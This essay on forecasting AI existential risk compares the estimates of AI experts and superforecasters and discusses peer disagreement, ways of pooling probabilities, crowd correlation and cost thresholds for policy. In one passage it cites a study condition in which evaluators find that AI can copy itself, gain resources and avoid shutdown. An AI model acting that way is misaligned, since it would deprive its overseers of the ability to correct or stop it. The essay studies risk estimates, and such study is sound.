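Other questions are about when the first publicly known advanced AI will appear, how much the United States spends on computer research and development, what share of US economic output comes from software and information services, and how many people in wealthy countries are in the labor force. The answers would help show whether AI's progress on tests has spread to the wider economy, one of the main areas where the skeptics of 2023 expected delay. The spending question also has a 2030 date, and the largest training run has already cost about as much as the experts expected for that year.

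The questions on other subjects cover global temperatures, wind and solar electricity, the cost of green hydrogen, carbon capture, and the use of nuclear weapons. Both groups also predicted that there would be about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. More results outside AI will give a better measure of general forecasting skill, but won't show who understands AI.

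If the world avoids disaster, we will learn almost nothing from the catastrophe questions, since both groups thought one very unlikely by 2030. The institute can learn more by checking whether people who accurately forecast events eight years ahead differ from the less accurate forecasters in their views of the risks by 2100. If they do, that would be better evidence than the 2025 scoring could provide, because people forecasting eight years ahead had to anticipate more of the changes that AI would bring.

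## How far should experts, and everyone else, defer to the lower estimates?

Most experts should probably move some of the way toward the superforecasters' estimates. The superforecasters' strong records are a reason to give their estimates some weight, but adopting their figures outright means assuming that those records carry over to a kind of event nobody has a record of predicting. How far experts should move depends on how much they trust each group and, to a surprising degree, on the arithmetic they use to combine the estimates.

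### When equally good judges disagree

Philosophers usually start with *epistemic peers*, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the equal weight view, that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. In his example, you and a friend watch a horse race. You are confident that Horse A won, and your friend is just as confident that Horse B did. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% sure in each such dispute that you were right. After 100 disputes, you would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that you were the better judge, without checking any results. Elga finds that absurd, so he thinks you should be only 50% sure in each dispute.

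Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a case closer to AI forecasting. Two meteorologists have equally good Brier scores and have studied the same data, but one gives a 55% chance of rain and the other 45%. Unless one of them has a special reason to think she had an advantage this time, each should move her estimate toward the other's.

Christensen also considers the reply that both estimates might be equally reasonable, so neither side needs to revise their estimate. He imagines a doctor who is 65% confident in a diagnosis that requires an excruciating treatment, while an equally able colleague is only 35% confident. He thinks it would be wrong for the doctor to prescribe the treatment while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's figure just as well. An AI expert who calls for costly restrictions because of a 20% risk faces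 the same difficulty if she grants that the evidence supports 0.12% equally well.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose two people study the same material, and one becomes 80% confident of a hypothesis while the other becomes 20% confident. If the material supports 20%, Kelly finds it implausible that both should move equally far, to 50%. He accepts that the person who judged correctly may have to move a little, but thinks the other should move much further. In another example, the evidence supports 30%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they average their estimates, they agree on 80%, which is still far too high. Kelly had taken a stronger position in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), where he argued that a peer's disagreement does not by itself undermine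 a view that someone has thoroughly examined.

Kelly's objection is hard for an expert to apply to herself, because someone who has misread the case for AI risk will feel as sure as someone who has read it correctly. But the objection suggests that experts and the public should respond differently. Kelly agrees that you should weigh your peers' opinions equally when they are all you know about a question. A member of the public who has never studied the arguments about AI is close to that position, knowing little beyond the two groups' estimates. An AI researcher who has spent years on the arguments has more evidence, and can reasonably move her estimate less if she has judged that evidence well.

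### When each side has different strengths

The experts and superforecasters aren't peers in this sense. Christensen thinks that when one person has more evidence, or is likely to respond to it better, the other should clearly move toward that person's view. In the AI dispute, the experts can claim more evidence and the superforecasters more skill at weighing it. Evidence is easier to pass on than skill, so an expert who has explained her reasons to the superforecasters at length has more cause to defer than one who hasn't, provided that their skill applies to AI risk.

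Elga extends his view to unequal judges. He says that when you and an adviser disagree, you should give your own conclusion the probability you would have given, before thinking the issue through, to being right in such a disagreement. An expert who would have said 60% beforehand can't raise it to 90% merely because she has gone through her argument again and still finds it convincing.

Someone in a disagreement may count the apparent absurdity of the other answer against it, if she would have expected absurd-looking answers to be wrong. Elga discusses two friends who split a modest restaurant bill and get $28 and $280 as each person's share. The one who got $28 can reasonably trust her own answer. But if her friend finds $28 equally absurd, and each has been right about equally often in past disputes of this kind, she should go back to giving her answer a 50% chance of being the right one.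 Some superforecasters presumably find an estimate of 25% as hard to believe as some experts find 0.12%. The two groups have no history of settled disputes about extinction that would show whose sense of absurdity to trust.

Elga's rule may also make it too easy to dismiss people who disagree. He describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion and need not treat her as a peer. An AI expert could reason the same way about forecasters she thinks are wrong about how soon AI will take over from humans and what goals it might have. The forecasters could reason the same way about her, and each group could dismiss the other because they disagree about so much.

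The experts and superforecasters have both answered questions with known outcomes, which gives them a neutral test of each other's judgment that Ann and Beth lack. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on those questions, and accuracy had no measurable link to estimates of long-term risk. Neither group has a good reason to dismiss the other based on these results.

An expert might trust the superforecasters' judgment completely but think they lack some of her information. In that case, she shouldn't simply copy their number. Elga's example is a weather forecaster who doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds. Your probability should follow the rule

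P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

where H is the event, P′ is the adviser's set of probabilities, and X is what you know and the adviser doesn't. In words, you should believe what the adviser would believe after learning X.

The 2023 study asked for forecasts of roughly this kind. The median skeptic put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 0.1%, but would have raised that to 1% if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. If an expert at an AI company has seen solid unpublished evidence of those abilities and defers to the skeptics on everything else, she should adopt 1%, which is ten times their stated figure.

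### Splitting the difference is not one rule

Two people can agree to give both groups equal weight and still get very different answers. One way is to average the probabilities. Another is to average the log odds, which comes to the same thing as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

average of probabilities = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

pooled odds = √(odds₁ × odds₂)

In Christensen's weather example, both rules give 50%. Kelly mentions an agnostic who gives a 50% chance that God exists and an atheist who gives 10%. The average of the probabilities is 30%, and the log-odds midpoint is 25%. The rules come apart when one estimate is very small. The table applies them to the final medians for existential catastrophe in the 2023 study and for AI-caused extinction in the 2022 tournament, both by 2100:

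| Weight on the lower estimate | 20% and 0.12%: probabilities | 20% and 0.12%: log odds | 3% and 0.38%: probabilities | 3% and 0.38%: log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 15% | 6.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| One half | 10% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Three quarters | 5.1% | 0.45% | 1.0% | 0.64% |

With equal weights, the choice of averaging rule changes the 2023 answer by a factor of six and the 2022 answer by a factor of about 1.6. The 2023 midpoints also need more caution because the organizers recruited both groups for their opposing views, so the average depends on how they chose them.

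Averaging probabilities makes sense if you think one group is right but can't tell which. Suppose two engineers inspect a bridge and put the chance of collapse at 20% and 0.12%. You know that one of them misread the plans, but not which one. The chance of collapse is then the average of the two, about 10%, which is high enough to justify staying off the bridge. The online post *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses a similar case, in which someone who knows nothing about a subject hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%.

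Averaging log odds makes more sense if each estimate reflects part of the evidence and neither is simply right or wrong. It also has a property called *external Bayesianity*, which means that if both groups agree on how strongly new evidence counts, you get the same answer whether you combine their estimates before or after they update on it. Suppose new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by five. The estimates of 20% and 0.12% become 56% and 0.6%, and their log-odds midpoint is 8%. Combining the original estimates first gives 1.7%, and multiplying those odds by five also gives 8%. Averaging probabilities lacks this property, giving 28% if the groups update first and 36% if you combine their estimates first.

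But the two groups often disagree about how much weight to give the same evidence. In the 2023 study, a theoretical solution to the alignment problem would have greatly reassured the concerned group but left the median skeptic's estimate unchanged. Such disagreements make the property less useful.

Averaging log odds has done well in tests. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared the methods on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters, and averaging log odds beat both averaging probabilities and taking the median. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, averaging log odds gave a Brier score of 0.116, better than the 0.122 from averaging probabilities. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the averaging method. However, the Metaculus comparison used probabilities from 1% to 99%, so it can't show which method works better when one group's estimate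 is 0.12%.

At such low probabilities, averaging log odds depends heavily on exactly how small the estimate is, which is the least trustworthy part of it. If the skeptics had said 0.0001% instead of 0.12%, the average probability would still be 10%, but the log-odds midpoint would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. Members of the public have changed their answers by more than that when they were given different examples and asked for odds. Averaging probabilities has the opposite weakness, because one high estimate can outweigh many low ones. If one person says 20% and nine say 0.12%, the average probability is 2.1%, while averaging log odds gives 0.2%.

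*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) examines a rule called *upco*, which in its simplest form multiplies two people's odds and can give an answer below both estimates. The paper explains that, for opinions about an objective chance, such as how often a bent coin lands heads, upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. Applied to 20% and 0.12%, it gives 0.03%. That would be right if both groups had started at 50% and independently found reasons to think a catastrophe unlikely, because their reasons would reinforce each other.

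Nobody has shown that the groups started at 50%. If both had started at 1%, the same reasoning would give 2.9%, because the experts' evidence would have raised the odds more than the skeptics' evidence lowered them. So the answer depends on the starting point, which is part of what the groups disagree about.

For someone with no opinion on the arguments, averaging probabilities seems the better default here. The 2023 study found that the groups held rival views of how the world changes, which is closer to the case of the engineers than to two people who each have different parts of the evidence. But that person still has to decide how likely each view is to be right, and the two views need not get equal weight.

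### How many opinions is a crowd worth?

Elga accepts that if 99 peers have independently assessed a question, their views should far outweigh yours. The tournament's 88 superforecasters were no longer independent after months of discussion, so his argument doesn't show that their views should far outweigh any single expert's.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n people is about as reliable as that of

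n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.3, the 88 superforecasters are worth about 3.2 independent people. The 29 AI experts who answered the extinction question are worth about 3.1. Counting heads would give the superforecasters 75% of the total weight, but on this assumption they would get about 51%. Nobody has measured the true correlation in either group, so these figures only show that the size of the crowd can matter very little.

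The correlation may be higher among the experts, many of whom come from one movement and have read the same authors. If it were 0.5, the 29 experts would be worth fewer than two independent people. The two groups also share some sources, since the organizers gave everyone the same list of earlier estimates. An expert should therefore compare the quality and independence of the groups' reasoning, and give little weight to the fact that there were more superforecasters.

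### The case for deferring

One of the best arguments for deference comes from the superforecaster who thought AI safety researchers had a strong motive to believe in the danger. In the same discussion, under the announcement by Rosenberg and colleagues, he said that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. If such an argument fails to persuade a group of intelligent people with good track records of anything close to its conclusion, he took that as an extremely strong sign that it isn't good enough to overcome this presumption. He thought the researchers' motive made this failure stronger evidence against their arguments, although the evidence about motives is thin on both sides. He would have seen the result quite differently if the superforecasters had all raised their estimates to 1% or 2%, which is still far below the experts' estimates.

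His background in philosophy may have contributed to this view. Philosophy is full of arguments with plausible premises that convince hardly anyone but their authors, and he had learned not to put much faith in such arguments. He wondered whether people on LessWrong trust argument more because discussion there has more often ended in agreement.

Another reader suggested that the experts use long arguments because their position is harder to defend. Nobody has built AGI, no technology that has killed more than a million people has been cheap and easy to copy, and no supply chain can run entirely without people. A skeptic can simply point to this record, but a worried expert needs several steps to explain why the future will differ from the past. The superforecaster agreed that this explained the long arguments but didn't think it excused them, because a position deserves no extra credit for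 being difficult to defend when the debate is about what is true, and positions that are hard to argue for are usually wrong.

He is right that the reason for an argument's length doesn't make its conclusion more likely. But the presumption against long arguments is only a starting point. It applies to every forecast of something unprecedented, including the ones that came true, and we can't learn from it how many did. A third reader asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on all subjects or makes an exception for AI. An exception would look like special pleading. If the group applies the same standard everywhere, we could check how well it has worked on other questions.

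When experts fail to persuade skilled forecasters, that is evidence for a lower estimate, but it would have to be very strong evidence to justify adopting the forecasters' figure. Suppose an expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thinks the skeptics would be twice as likely to remain unconvinced if no catastrophe were coming as they would be if one were. By Bayes' rule, learning that they remain unconvinced should lower her estimate to 11%. If she thinks they would be five times as likely, it should fall to about 5%. To reach the skeptics' 0.12%, she would have to think them about 200 times as likely, which would mean that they almost never fail to recognize a real danger.

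That is hard to believe, because superforecasters in the tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

### The case against deferring

The superforecasters earned their record on short-range questions about familiar subjects, and their low probabilities raise a separate problem. In highlights from his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger admits that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He says the figures could be too high or too low, but he thinks it's important to document them.

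Researchers could test this further with questions about rare events that resolve within a year, such as a coup in a stable democracy. Suppose superforecasters gave about 0.4% on each of 99 independent questions, and none of the events happened. If such events really happened 3% of the time, the chance of that result would be 0.97⁹⁹, or just under 5%. About 100 questions would therefore be enough to cast serious doubt on a true rate of 3%, and about 300 would do the same for a true rate of 1%, if again none of the events happened. Good results would not show that the forecasters understand AI, but they would remove one reason for doubting their small numbers.

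Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. For AI catastrophe, the base rate depends almost entirely on what counts as similar. Under a rule devised by Pierre-Simon Laplace, an event that has never happened in n trials has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next trial. Our species has survived for about 3,000 centuries, which gives a 0.03% chance of extinction in the next century. If we count only the arrivals of a species or machine more capable than humans, there have been no trials, and the rule gives 50%. Neither number is a serious estimate of the risk, since the rule just turns a choice of comparison into a probability. Skeptics and worried experts both make that choice before they start calculating.

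All these objections apply to the experts as well. They also have no track record on extinction and no precedents to draw on, and nobody has tested whether events they call 20% likely decades ahead happen 20% of the time. An expert who gives the superforecasters' estimates less weight for these reasons has to give her own less weight too, so the relative weight of the two groups stays about the same. The objections justify more uncertainty about the risk, but they don't justify more confidence in the higher figure.

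The arguments therefore support some movement by most experts toward the lower estimates, because few of them could have expected in advance to be right nearly every time they disagreed with a skilled forecaster who had heard their reasons. The same reasoning applies to superforecasters. One who thinks AI experts would be right in one such dispute out of ten should not stay at 0.12%. Giving a tenth of the weight to the experts' 20% and the rest to 0.12% produces an average of 2.1%.

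Experts who defer should publish two figures, one based on the arguments alone and one that also takes other people's views into account. If both groups in the 2023 study had moved to 1.7% and published only that, a government minister might have taken their agreement as independent confirmation, when each group had simply averaged its own estimate with the other's.

### Combining the two groups

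Good Judgment, the superforecasting company, rejects the choice between superforecasters and experts. It holds that the best results come from using both together as much as possible. There is a mathematical reason to expect some benefit. For any set of estimates,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

The variance is never negative, so the average estimate is always at least as accurate as the individual estimates are on average, and the benefit grows as they disagree more. A mixture of the two groups' estimates isn't guaranteed to beat the better group, but it does when the groups err in opposite directions by similar amounts.

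In the tournament's best-known misses, the experts and superforecasters erred in the same direction. On the four AI tests, an equal mix of their forecasts would have given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 17%, better than the superforecasters' 9.7% but worse than the experts' 24.6%. On the price of green hydrogen, the mix would have been more accurate than the experts' forecast but less accurate than the superforecasters'. Combining the forecasts would have limited the error for someone who didn't know which group to trust on each subject, but it would have been less accurate than picking the right group.

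These calculations only combine finished forecasts. Mixed teams might do better, since experts could correct technical errors and superforecasters could challenge overconfidence. They might also do worse if everyone adopts the same mistake. To find out, organizers would need to randomly assign people to expert, superforecaster and mixed teams, then score all three on the same questions. The 2022 tournament doesn't allow this comparison, because everyone worked first in a team of only experts or only superforecasters and later in a mixed one.

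Decision-makers need explanations as well as numbers, which is another reason to use both experts and forecasters. Karger says a policymaker can hardly rely on an unexplained figure from people recruited online, and will find it easier to use analysts who can describe the mechanisms that matter. Experts can often describe those mechanisms, and forecasters can check whether the probabilities attached to them are reasonable.

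### When the difference matters for a decision

One skeptic in the 2023 study thought that a 1% risk and a 25% risk deserve the same policy response. Whether that is true depends on what the response costs. A measure is worth taking if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost, which happens when

risk > cost / (share of the risk it removes × size of the loss)

Some invented measures show how this works, with each cost given as a fraction of the loss that a catastrophe would cause:

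| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth taking if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | 0.001% | 5% | 0.02% |
| A large research program | 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% |
| A halt lasting many years | 1% | 50% | 2% |

People who put the risk at 1% and 25% should both support the tests and the research program. They should disagree about the halt, because at 1% it would cost twice as much as it was worth. The skeptic's claim therefore holds only for cheap precautions. But most of the skeptics put the risk well below 1%. At 0.12%, the research program is only just worth its cost, and a small change in the assumptions would reverse that conclusion.

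The choice of pooling rule can also determine whether someone should support the halt. If they give the two groups equal weight, averaging the 2023 medians as probabilities gives 10%, which is high enough to support it, but averaging the log odds gives 1.7%, which is low enough to oppose it.

The claim can also fail when a measure against AI risk makes other dangers worse. Suppose halting AI would remove the risk but delay medical advances that would have saved many lives. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may still favor halting it, while someone who puts it at 1% may think a halt would kill more people than it saved. Similarly, when a budget is fixed, two people who both think reducing AI risk deserves more money can still disagree about whether the next million dollars should go to that or to preventing nuclear war.

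What a government should do now also depends on how soon the danger is likely to come. In her interview with Karger, Rodriguez suggested that both groups' views point to many of the same precautions, since the skeptics also saw a serious danger over the next 1,000 years, and that the skeptics might simply feel less urgency. But if AI is likely to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, safety research has to start at once. If the date is 2450, much of it can wait until people know what the systems look like, and work on today's models may be useless by then.

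### A decision that had to use both sets of forecasts

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) shows how the choice between the groups can affect a real analysis. Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, asked whether a philanthropist should pay to speed up science. He studied biological risk rather than AI risk, but he used forecasts from the same tournament, which he considered the best available. He estimated that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. But faster science could also bring forward what he calls the "time of perils", the period after terrorists become able to design viruses deadlier than any in nature.

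The groups disagreed about this danger, though not enormously. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and domain experts gave 10.25%. When Clancy converted the tournament's forecasts into annual risks, the experts' forecasts implied a death rate from the new dangers 20 times as high as the superforecasters' did, and a risk of extinction 140 times as high. As with AI, the disagreement was much larger for the more extreme outcome.

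Clancy didn't have to choose between the groups as long as he left out the possibility that civilization would end. The benefits of faster science outweighed the harm unless the new dangers raised the annual death rate by more than about 0.15 percentage points, and the tournament's forecasts were well below that.

The choice of forecasts mattered once he included the end of civilization. With the experts' forecasts, the risk from faster science outweighed its benefits in one version of his model if the long-run future was worth more than 100 years of present human welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, that threshold was far higher. It would be about 14,000 years if it rises in inverse proportion to the extinction risk and nothing else changes.

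Combining the two sets of forecasts would leave the same problem, because the answer depends on how they are averaged. On the same rough assumption, averaging the annual extinction risks would put the break-even value at about 200 years, while averaging their log odds would put it at nearly 1,200. A philanthropist who thinks the future is worth 500 years of present welfare would oppose faster science under the first method and support it under the second.

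Faster science could still be worthwhile even if the experts' forecasts are right. Clancy considers the possibility that research will eventually produce defenses that end the time of perils, in which case faster science could shorten that period. He leans toward the superforecasters' estimates but reports results for both groups, so readers who trust the experts more can see which of his conclusions would change.
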